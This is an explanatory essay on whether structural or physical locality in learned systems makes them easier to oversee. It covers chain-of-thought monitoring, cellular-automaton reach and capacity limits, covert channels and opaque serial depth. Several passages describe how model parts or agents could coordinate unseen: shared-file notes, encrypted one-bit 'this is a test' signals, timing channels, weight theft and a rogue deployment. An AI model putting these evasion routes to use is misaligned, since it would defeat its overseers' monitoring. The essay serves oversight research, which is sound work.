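# Does physical or structural locality make learned systems easier to oversee?

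## What locality is and what overseers need from it

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models are the best-known kind. A learned system is local when its design or hardware limits which parts can exchange information, which parts run together, or which parts a given piece of training data can change. Most large models are barely local, because almost any part can influence almost any later part. Some AI safety researchers ask whether tighter limits would make capable models easier to understand, monitor, edit and contain, and whether the limits would stop parts of a model, or several models, from working together unobserved.

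The question has become more pressing because a signal developers use to monitor models is becoming less dependable. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers have a second model read these steps for signs of trouble. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, rated the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal now available. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged this decline in dependability for the model GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported it for frontier models more widely.

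Some researchers therefore look to architecture for another signal. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) argue that monitors will need a signal that a model does not produce voluntarily. It should be hard to mask without losing much of the ability being monitored, and cheap enough for companies to read all the time. They think the network's layout could supply this signal, but they have not yet run the experiments for their proposed design.

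### Neural networks in brief

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers, called activations, change with the input to the network. Training sets the weights, which then usually stay fixed while people use the model. For each training example, an algorithm computes how the error would change with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In an ordinary network, any example can change any weight.

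Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons that goes by the abbreviation MLP. An attention head takes in information from the current position and all earlier ones, giving some positions more weight than others. The MLP block works on the current position alone, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out. Both add their results to the stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches a given layer at position $i$ as

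$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ stands for the token itself, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ for its place in the text, and each $\Delta_c(i)$ for what one earlier component $c$ has added. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, the vector has 768 numbers.

Because the contributions simply add up, a component can pick up what another one wrote many layers earlier. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) draws the consequence that the output of any component can influence any later one, adjacent or not. The number of possible links is enormous. Wang counted about 630 million candidate pairs of writer and reader in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, an open research model with 6.9 billion weights, and scored each pair by

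$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which the writer adds to the stream, $R$ is the matrix through which the reader takes from it, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reader reads mostly from the directions the writer uses. Between 70 and 89% of the pairs of attention heads scored far from the chance level, some well above it and others well below, and strong coupling often spanned many layers. Such a map shows which channels the weights permit, but not which of them carry anything on a particular text.

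Single neurons are hard to interpret too. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, so that concepts share neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and they call a neuron that helps represent several unrelated concepts polysemantic. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The slight overlap between them does little harm when few concepts are active at once. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor units for dividing a network into parts. Attention heads are also polysemantic, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

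Researchers look for a circuit, the small set of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour. They test whether they have found it by ablation, which means switching a part off, or fixing it at its average value, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Wang, for instance, sorted attention heads into communities by how strongly they couple. Ablating one community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a pattern from earlier in its input. A stricter test from neuroscience is the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this test to artificial networks.

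### Four limits that go by one name

"Local" can refer to a limit on connections, activity, learning or physical position, and a system can have any one of these limits without the others.

In a weight-sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Every neuron may still run on every input.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has sparse activity. A small router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and the others stay idle for that token. The weights inside each expert are normally dense, though, and all the experts add their outputs to the same residual stream, where every later component can use them.

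Gradient routing limits which weights each training example can change, based on labels that developers give the data. For example, texts labeled as virology might update only one reserved block of the network. This restriction applies only during training. Afterwards, the reserved block may run on every input and exchange information with the whole network, and developers can only find out by testing whether the knowledge of virology stayed in that block.

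Physical locality depends on where parts sit and how hard it is to move data between them. Neuromorphic chips place memory beside computation and usually communicate by brief events, or spikes, which gives designers a reason to limit long-distance communication. Distance alone does not impose this limit. A cluster of graphics processors spreads one model over many chips, but Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that the links between those chips have enough speed and bandwidth to support dense connections throughout. They contrast this with the brain, where signals travel slowly and carry little information.

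Connections and physical position are easy to confuse because designers can restrict a network's connections as if its neurons had physical positions. In brain-inspired modular training, researchers assign each neuron an invented position and penalise long connections. According to Seet and colleagues, on small tasks this reportedly made networks more modular and interpretable, with slightly worse performance. They add that the positions exist only for bookkeeping. The positions don't affect the underlying hardware. Conversely, an engineer can run a densely connected network on a neuromorphic chip, though this increases traffic on the chip. The limits on connections, activity and learning all count as structural locality because design or training sets them.

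### What overseers have to do

Oversight consists of four jobs: understanding how a system works, monitoring it as it runs, removing or editing a capability, and containing its effects. Taylor and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, which covers audits before release, monitoring in use and investigation after an incident. Their definition leaves out editing and containment, which are ways of acting on what an overseer finds.

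Of overseers' needs, understanding is the hardest for a design to meet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Seet and colleagues compare closing it to biology, where researchers break a phenomenon into sub-functions and then match each one to the part of the organism that performs it. If locality works as hoped, it makes this matching easier.

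Monitoring requires less. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor needs a reliable sign that a model is using its knowledge of virology, but not an account of how the model stores it. One candidate is the routing record of an MoE model, the log of which experts handled each token at each layer. Monitors have to run constantly, so their cost matters. Watts and Sokol note that having a language model read chains of thought can add as much as 20% to the cost of running the system.

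An editor needs the capability to be in a part of the system they can change, and that part should support little else. The editor does not need to understand the system fully. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to change patients' behaviour without fully understanding the brain, and engineers steer language models by adding a vector to their activations. Seet and colleagues call this controllability, and regard it as weaker than interpretability but easier to attain.

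Containment depends on which tools, networks and other systems a model can reach, and on whether an overseer can cut it off. An overseer can contain a system that nobody understands. Internal locality helps with containment when the system is divided into parts that an overseer can act on separately, for example when operators can disable one module and leave the rest running.

Hidden coordination threatens all of these jobs. It occurs when parts of a system, or several systems, act towards a joint result in a way that the overseer's chosen observations do not show. It need not be intentional, and whether coordination is hidden depends on what the overseer watches. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look: internal activations, chains of thought, external actions and messages between agents. If two agents coordinate by leaving notes in a shared file,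 an overseer who reads only their messages will miss it, but one who also reads the file can see it. Coordination could also be hidden within a single model. Watts and Sokol concede that a model might build a dangerous capability out of benign ones, such as general chemistry and planning, in which case no component labelled as dangerous would need to run.

### An older hope

The idea that a divided network would be easier to understand is older than the worry about chains of thought. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, hoped that engineers could inspect a network module by module and combine what they learned. They treated each network as a graph of neurons, had an algorithm split it into 12 clusters $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$, and measured the quality of the split by

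$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $X_i$, and the denominator is the total strength of all its neurons' connections. A low value means that connections are strong within clusters and weak between them. Trained image classifiers usually scored lower than untrained ones, and large networks trained on the ImageNet photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues could also train small networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

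These results were relative. A precursor to the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and five of its ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were less clusterable than any of their own shuffled copies. The measure is also based only on the weights, so tightly connected neurons may not share a function that a person would recognise.

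In a 2025 list of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues named mixture-of-experts models, weight sparsity and modular training as possible ways to build networks that are easier to decompose. This would spare developers the expense of training a model and then dissecting it. But they noted that many attempts to make activations interpretable by design had reduced performance, and that superposition had still occurred.

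### The argument for locality

Stripped down, the case has three premises:

1. A local system has fewer paths by which one part can influence another.
2. Fewer paths leave an overseer less to inspect.
3. The less there is to inspect, the less can stay hidden.

Locality means fewer paths almost by definition when it limits connections, although information may still travel indirectly through intermediate parts. Limiting activity closes paths only for the current token, and limiting learning doesn't close any.

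It is less obvious that fewer paths mean less to inspect. Seet and colleagues argue for it by analogy with simpler models. A generalised additive model computes its output as

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

with a separate function for each input, so an analyst can isolate what every input contributes. The price is that the model misses interactions between inputs, and terms that restore them multiply quickly. Such models hold their own on small tables of data, while neural networks win on images and language. There is a further difficulty in the proposal itself. To make up for slow, narrow links, Seet and colleagues want each node of a local system to compute more elaborate functions, which moves complexity out of the wiring and into the parts. They suggest charging a cost for complicated interactions inside a node, but they have measured none of this, and they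 grant that the brain, their main example of a local system, is hardly interpretable in the ordinary sense.

An overseer also does not always need locality to separate two functions. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, switching off selected neurons failed to separate the tasks, with a double dissociation score of 0.00, and a better search for neurons raised the score only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues rotated the coordinates so that each axis mixed many neurons, and switched off directions instead, the score reached 0.37. A more flexible transformation gave 0.47. The tasks used largely separate directions in the same neurons. The evidence for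 language models is weaker, because the team judged the separation of grammar from meaning by which sentences each set of directions grouped together.

The last premise, that less to inspect means less can stay hidden, is the one that must be tested against later evidence. The number of paths doesn't determine how much each path can carry. Wang identified a two-dimensional slice of the residual stream whose deletion destroyed 82 to 96% of the ability to copy from context in six models. The smallest was GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. A capability can therefore depend on a channel that an inspector might easily overlook. Two parts connected by a single narrow link could still coordinate through it, perhaps in a form that nobody can read. An overseer who has found the link and can interpret what passes through it is much better off, because there is only one place to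 monitor or cut.

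## How far and how much information can travel under a locality constraint

A narrow link between two parts helps an overseer only if it is narrow compared with what the parts might send, and only if no other link goes around it. Simple arithmetic goes a long way towards checking both conditions. It is easiest to follow for a neural cellular automaton (NCA), a grid of cells that repeatedly update by one learned rule, each reading only its neighbours. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, write the update of cell $i$ at step $t$ as

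$$s_{i,t+1} = f_\phi[\mathcal{N}(s_{i,t})] + s_{i,t}$$

where $s$ is the cell's state (a list of numbers), $\mathcal{N}$ is its neighbourhood, and $f_\phi$ is a small neural network that all the cells share.

### Reach

Suppose the neighbourhood extends $r$ cells in every direction, diagonals included. At the start, a cell's state depends on that cell alone. After one step it depends on a square $2r+1$ cells wide. Every further step adds $r$ cells on each side, because the cell reads neighbours up to $r$ away and each of those already depends on a square of its own. After $t$ steps, then, a cell's state depends on at most

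$$(2rt+1)^2$$

starting cells, and a signal needs at least $d/r$ steps to cover a distance of $d$ cells. In a grid of 201 by 201 cells, opposite corners are 200 diagonal moves apart, so with $r = 1$ the crossing takes at least 200 steps. In less time than that, nothing in one corner can affect the other, whatever weights training has produced.

Real runs can take far longer. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) gave their automaton 13,000 steps to solve mazes of this size. In their design, walls block information, so signals must follow the corridors. Each cell also has a 0.8 probability of updating at each step, so a signal in a corridor one cell wide waits 1.25 steps at each cell on average. On smaller mazes, they compared an automaton with a model in which every position can read every other. On the 679 mazes that both solved, the automaton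 took an average of 42.3 prediction steps to settle on its answer, and the fully connected model took 3.3.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of delay since the 1980s. Linial (1987), in *Distributive Graph Algorithms*, considered processors at the nodes of a network that communicate only with their neighbours in synchronised rounds. He put no limit on message length and treated local computation as instant, so distance was the only obstacle. Ghaffari (2025), in *Distributed Graph Algorithms*, makes this precise. After $t$ rounds, a node's output is a function of the part of the network within $t$ links of it, and $t$ rounds are enough to compute any such function.

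Some problems take many rounds under these rules, and others take surprisingly few. Colouring the nodes of a path with two colours so that no neighbours match takes a number of rounds proportional to the path's length. With too few rounds, there are two nodes so far apart that neither has received any information from the middle of the stretch between them. Their colours must match if the distance between them is even and differ if it is odd. Moving one node from beyond the pair into the middle changes that distance by one, which reverses the right answer. Neither node has received any information about the move, so each chooses the same colour as before, and the algorithm gets one of the two paths wrong.

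With three colours, the same task takes only $\tfrac{1}{2}\log^* n$ rounds on a path of $n$ nodes, give or take a constant. Here $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm of $n$ to reach 1 or below, and it is only 5 even for some numbers with almost 20,000 digits. Linial proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than $\log^* n$ on a closely related problem, choosing nodes on a ring so that no two are adjacent and no more can be added. In *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (1992), he later asked more generally to what extent processors can reach a global solution from local data.

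How far information can travel depends on the time available. Ghaffari notes that any problem is solvable in a number of rounds proportional to the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes. An overseer can therefore use locality to rule out a response from a distant part only within a period shorter than the time a signal takes to cross the network. Etcheverry and colleagues built an automaton for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on small coloured grids. It is 32 cells wide and runs for 64 steps, so a signal, which can cross it in 31 steps, has time to cross and return.

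### What local rules can compute eventually

Given enough time and space, even very simple local rules can compute anything a computer can. The standard example is Rule 110, one of the 256 rules for updating a row of two-state cells based only on each cell and its immediate neighbours. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, a 1 becomes a 0 if the cells on both sides hold a 1, and all other cells stay the same. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that this rule is universal, as Stephen Wolfram had conjectured in 1985.

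Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into a starting row for Rule 110. The recipe first translates the machine into a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of further strings. Each step of the computation reads the next letter of the string and takes the next entry in the list, returning to the top of the list after the last entry. If the letter is a Y, the step adds that entry to the end of the string. The recipe then encodes the string and the list as gliders, patterns that travel along the row intact, and collisions between gliders carry out the reading and adding. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) fills in details of the proof, such as how to decode the result, and confirms that it meets a formal definition of local simulation.

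Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, report that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Researchers had first assumed that the slowdown would be exponential.

In Cook's construction, a particular 14-bit string appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine eventually halts. No general procedure can decide whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide from the starting row whether that string will ever appear. An overseer may therefore know the whole rule, which fits in an eight-line table, and still have no general way to predict the system's long-run behaviour. The proof requires an infinite row and unlimited time, so it doesn't prevent anyone from finding out what a 32 by 32 grid does in 64 steps by running it.

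### Capacity

Now draw a line across the grid. In a single step, cells on the far side can read only those near-side cells that lie within $r$ of the line, so anything new that crosses must be in the states of those cells. Over a whole run, the information that crosses in one direction is at most

$$I \le T \times n \times b$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of near-side cells within reach of the line, and $b$ the number of bits each cell can hold.

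Each cell of the ARC-AGI automaton holds 512 numbers, or channels. Of these, 32 store the puzzle's input and never change, which leaves 480 that can carry messages. Assume 16 bits per channel. A line down the middle then passes up to

$$32 \times 480 \times 16 = 245{,}760 \text{ bits}$$

per step in one direction, or about 15.7 million bits in 64 steps. The whole answer is much smaller. It has 1,024 cells with one of 12 symbols in each, which takes $1{,}024 \times \log_2 12$, or about 3,700 bits. One step has room for the answer more than 60 times over, and the full run has room for it more than 4,000 times. To keep a full answer from crossing during the run, a designer would have to hold each boundary cell to less than 1.8 bits per step.

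Even with small cells, the limit is high if the run is long. The automaton for the large mazes has only 16 channels, but with 201 cells along the line and 13,000 steps, the same calculation gives a limit of about 669 million bits.

The usable amount of information is lower, partly because each update adds a change to a cell's old state instead of replacing it, so the cell resends much of what it has already sent. In the ARC-AGI automaton, each cell also skips a tenth of its updates at random, and then has nothing new to send. After each update, the automaton rescales the channels in groups of 16 so that each group, treated as a vector, has a fixed length. Any 15 of the numbers in a group therefore determine the last one except for its sign.

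Noise lowers the figure further by drowning the finest digits. Under Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise, a channel carries at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per use, where $S$ is the variance of the signal and $N$ that of the noise. If the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, $S/N$ is 100 and a channel carries about 3.3 bits instead of 16. The ceiling for the ARC-AGI automaton would drop to about 51,000 bits per step, still nearly 14 times the size of the answer.

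Etcheverry and colleagues trained their maze and Sudoku automata with occasional noise and with patches of cells reset to zero. To work under these conditions, a rule has to keep values far enough apart that noise doesn't obscure the differences, and cells near a damaged patch must hold enough information to restore it. Extra noise at test time slightly improved accuracy, so these rules evidently don't depend on the finest digits of the cells' values. Another rule could still use those digits whenever noise is absent, so an overseer who relies on noise to limit how much information cells can carry has to keep the noise on.

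### Chips and short messages

Engineers know this kind of accounting from chip design. Thompson (1984), in *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI*, assumed that a wire carries one bit per unit of time and that a cut of length $k$ severs at most $k$ wires, so that at most $kT$ bits can cross in time $T$. Take a chip of length $L$ and width $W$, and suppose its task forces $I$ bits across a cut in each direction. Then $WT \ge I$ and $LT \ge I$. Multiplying the two, with area $A = LW$, gives

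$$AT^2 \ge I^2$$

Thompson's *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI* (1979) established that a Fourier transform of $N$ points requires $AT^2 > N^2/16$ on any chip with any algorithm, where $A$ is the chip's area and $T$ is the time taken. Halving the time on a chip already at this limit therefore takes at least four times the area.

Wiring determines where a chip falls on this trade-off. In *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, Thompson (1980) designed small chips whose cells connect only to their neighbours, as in a cellular automaton. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these chips compute an $N$-point Fourier transform in roughly $\sqrt{N}$ time on roughly $N$ area. His fast chips take time proportional to $\log^2 N$, but their long wires increase the area to nearly $N^2$.

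Limits on distance and message size can also combine. Ghaffari describes a version of Linial's model in which each message has only about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of processors. If messages can be any size, the processors can estimate the smallest number of links whose removal would split their network in a number of rounds proportional to its diameter $D$. With short messages, they need at least roughly $D + \sqrt{n}$ rounds, so the task can take many rounds even when the diameter is small.

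*What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019) shows that these limits also apply to a kind of learned system, graph neural networks, in which the nodes of a graph exchange learned messages. The number of layers corresponds to the number of rounds, and the number of values each node holds corresponds to the length of a message. If ordinary processors can't solve a problem within a given number of rounds and message length, a network of matching depth and width can't either, however it is trained.

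All of these results depend on the task requiring a large, known amount of information to cross. Someone looking for hidden coordination doesn't know how much information that coordination would require.

### Narrow compared with what

Channels within a language model differ greatly in how much information they can carry. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most $\log_2 200{,}000$, or about 17.6 bits. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits at a single position, about 3,700 times as much. This makes written tokens an attractive place for a checkpoint, but attention heads can also read earlier positions directly. Researchers therefore measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without a human-readable step.

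The table gives the minimum number of tokens needed to carry messages of different sizes, and the minimum number of steps needed to carry them across the middle of the ARC-AGI automaton. The calculation uses the upper limits above and ignores noise.

| Message | Bits | Fewest tokens | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A full ARC-AGI answer | about 3,700 | 209 | 1 |
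| One residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers | 65,536 | 3,722 | 1 |
| All the weights of a model with 6.9 billion of them, at 16 bits each | about 110 billion | about 6.3 billion | about 450,000 |

A limit on how much information can travel matters for oversight only if it is small relative to the message overseers want to block. A cap on traffic can seriously hinder the theft of a model's weights, because the thief has to move billions of tokens' worth of data. But it would not stop one part of a system from signaling "this is a test" to another, because that takes one bit if both parts already attach the same meaning to it, and any channel wide enough for useful work can carry one bit.

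### A monitor on the only path

A monitor can gain something from a single path even when the path is wide. Let $X$ be what part A knows, $M$ everything that passes along the link, and $Y$ what part B ends up with. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ can influence $Y$ only through $M$, and nothing else connects them, the data-processing inequality holds:

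$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;M)$$

The proof is short. One can break down what $M$ and $Y$ together reveal about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;M) + I(X;Y \mid M) = I(X;Y) + I(X;M \mid Y)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because once $M$ is known, $Y$ gives no further information about $X$. The second term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

Part B can't extract more information about A than the link carried, however capable B is. A monitor that records the link in full therefore has everything B received. A full record must include the timing of messages, since covert channels can hide information in delays. The inequality also applies to a monitor that keeps only a summary, because the summary can't contain more information about $X$ than $M$ does and will often contain less. An overseer who deletes part of the traffic or adds noise to it permanently limits what B can learn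 about A from that traffic.

A monitor can also record a message without being able to read it. Suppose A and B share a secret bit $K$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and A sends its own bit $X$ flipped whenever $K$ is 1. The message reveals nothing about $X$ to anyone without $K$, but B recovers $X$ exactly. The inequality doesn't apply here because its condition is violated by $K$, which is a second connection between A and B. In a trained network, the two parts could have acquired something like $K$ during training, before the monitor started recording. If $K$ is independent of $X$, the capacity bound still holds, so a link that carries one bit can't deliver more than one bit about $X$, even to a receiver that has $K$.

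### Shortcuts

The reach and capacity figures hold only if the overseer has counted every link. Suppose an engineer adds a shared bus, a channel that every cell can write to and read from. Opposite corners of the 201 by 201 grid are now two steps apart, one to write and one to read, instead of 200. The capacity formula also fails, because traffic on the bus never passes through the boundary cells. An overseer can correct the formula by adding the width of the bus to every cut, but if the bus is wide, the new limit may be too loose to be useful.

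A skip connection links two distant parts directly, so information can pass quickly between the regions around its ends. One skip connection between opposite corners cuts the crossing from 200 steps to one, and the information it carries also bypasses any boundary between them. A transformer's residual stream is this kind of shortcut, so the number of layers between two components is a poor guide to how separate they are.

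The ARC-AGI automaton uses a global embedding, a learned description of the task that is 128 numbers long and is copied into every cell before the first step. At 16 bits per number, this gives the whole grid 2,048 bits that never cross a boundary between cells. A cell's state therefore depends on something outside its square of neighbours, and two distant cells can coordinate by using the same description. They can't send each other messages through it, because it is fixed before the run begins. If the system recomputed the description from all the cells at every step, it would be a bus, and distant cells could communicate through it.

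Smaller design choices also affect how far information travels. Many networks rescale their activations by an average over all positions, which immediately gives every position a number computed from the whole grid. Etcheverry and colleagues avoid this by rescaling within each cell. However, their Sudoku grids wrap around, so cells on opposite edges are neighbours. This cuts the greatest distance between cells on a 9 by 9 board from eight steps to four. A line down the middle also no longer separates the two halves, because they touch at the outer edges.

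Even the radius $r$ may differ from what the neighbourhood size suggests. Spitznagel and Keuper's software library for building these automata can optionally apply two layers of perception in each step, which doubles the reach of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Another option lets training choose which positions a cell reads. In that case the designer never sets $r$, so an overseer has to work it out from the trained system.

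Strict locality makes long-range tasks slow, which gives developers a practical reason to add shortcuts. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that future versions keep mostly local connections but add a few low-bandwidth, long-range channels. Any of these could break the reach bound, but if the channels are few and have a fixed width, an overseer can still count their bits and monitor each one.

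## How long a system can compute between readable steps

Limits on distance and capacity restrict what information can reach a part of a system, but not how much the system can compute with that information before an overseer can next check it. When a language model writes out its reasoning, an overseer can read each token, so the relevant quantity is the amount of computation between one token and the next.

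### Why transformers write long reasoning down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an ordinary transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. This is because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and attention in one layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. Information therefore moves up a layer each time it passes between positions, so a chain of dependent steps inside the activations ends at the top layer, however long the text is. To continue the chain, the model has to turn its result into a token, which re-enters at the bottom layer.

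The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A large model does billions of calculations in parallel at each token, which is enough for many tasks. But complexity theorists believe that for some problems, no reasonable amount of parallel work can replace sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions one after another under uncertainty.

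Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, hope that working out the most dangerous plans takes more dependent steps than a model can fit between two tokens. If so, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text, where a monitor has a chance of noticing it. Their examples of dangerous plans include a model setting up a rogue deployment inside the company that built it.

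### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a number, opaque serial depth. They describe a model's whole run as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The length of a path is the number of gates on it, and the depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is

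$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through a circuit. Because of the minimum, the depth doesn't depend on how engineers wrote the program. "Reasonable size" means polynomial in the number of weights, which excludes a lookup table with an answer for every possible input. An analyst marks the points in the run that people can read, which for an ordinary model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between readable points.

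Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its non-linear function, which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and applies its function (1 step), for a total of 4. The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition, for a total of 3. The depth is therefore $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$ steps.

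Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, so very wide layers add little depth. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, takes 4,490 steps at its maximum text length. Twenty-two of the layers take input from at most 512 tokens and contribute 169 steps each. The other four can take input from the whole text and contribute 181 each, and the input and output stages add 48. Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, takes 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps to the smaller model and 20 to the larger one.

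These figures are upper bounds because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measured the depth of a circuit they could write down. They also released a program that calculates depth automatically, and its results are about 28% higher than their own.

### How architecture changes the count

The table shows how depth grows with the number of layers $L$, the number of tokens $T$ and the width of the activations $D$, leaving out constant factors. $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps.

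| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with an unreadable long-term memory | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can run along the text as well as up through the layers. In latent reasoning (the third row), the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so each reasoning step adds a full pass to the path. With 1,000 such steps, the path length for a model like Gemma 3 1B would grow from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

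A system that runs step by step isn't necessarily deep, though. Mamba, a language model design, normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but engineers can compute the same result largely in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count it as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

A mixture-of-experts model can have many weights without being deep. The experts in a layer sit side by side, so adding more of them widens the layer without lengthening any path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these models probably have lower depth than dense ones. Their program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them active for each token, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B.

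That comparison is weaker than it looks because the MoE model had 28 layers and the dense model, Gemma, had 48. At Gemma's depth per layer, a 28-layer model would have a depth of about 6,600, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The MoE model also ran on only 512 tokens, but this matters much less because, by the hand-derived formula, cutting Gemma's text to that length removes only 128 steps.

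The same program later gave the opposite result. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, report a depth of 21,235 for the MoE model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. They explain that the MoE figure is inflated because the model's code sorts tokens by expert and then restores their order. This sorting only makes the model run faster, so it doesn't belong in the count. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the experts, and for now the number of layers is the better guide to depth.

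### Which steps count as readable

All these figures depend on which points in the computation the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for such a point. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. The other is what training optimised the point to do. For example, text that a model learned to write by imitating people is likely to mean what people would take it to mean.

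Sheffield and colleagues, writing for the AI safety group Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training. In their version, a point counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code or images as well as prose.
- Developers have not since added outputs without such a meaning, such as vectors or invented tokens.
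- Developers have not altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

They add that training must not send gradients from later computation back through the point. Those gradients would change its contents into whatever is useful to the next layers, with no pressure to keep them understandable.

A developer can check all of this from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use, but this means the measure leaves out much of what happens afterwards. If reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, turns the chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to separate today's models from designs that bypass text altogether.

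They also allow more powerful gates, which can perform any operation on two 32-bit values, and cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ of them. Gemma 3 1B then drops from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two methods are not comparable. For a standard transformer with hidden width $d$ and text length $S$, depth is roughly

$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

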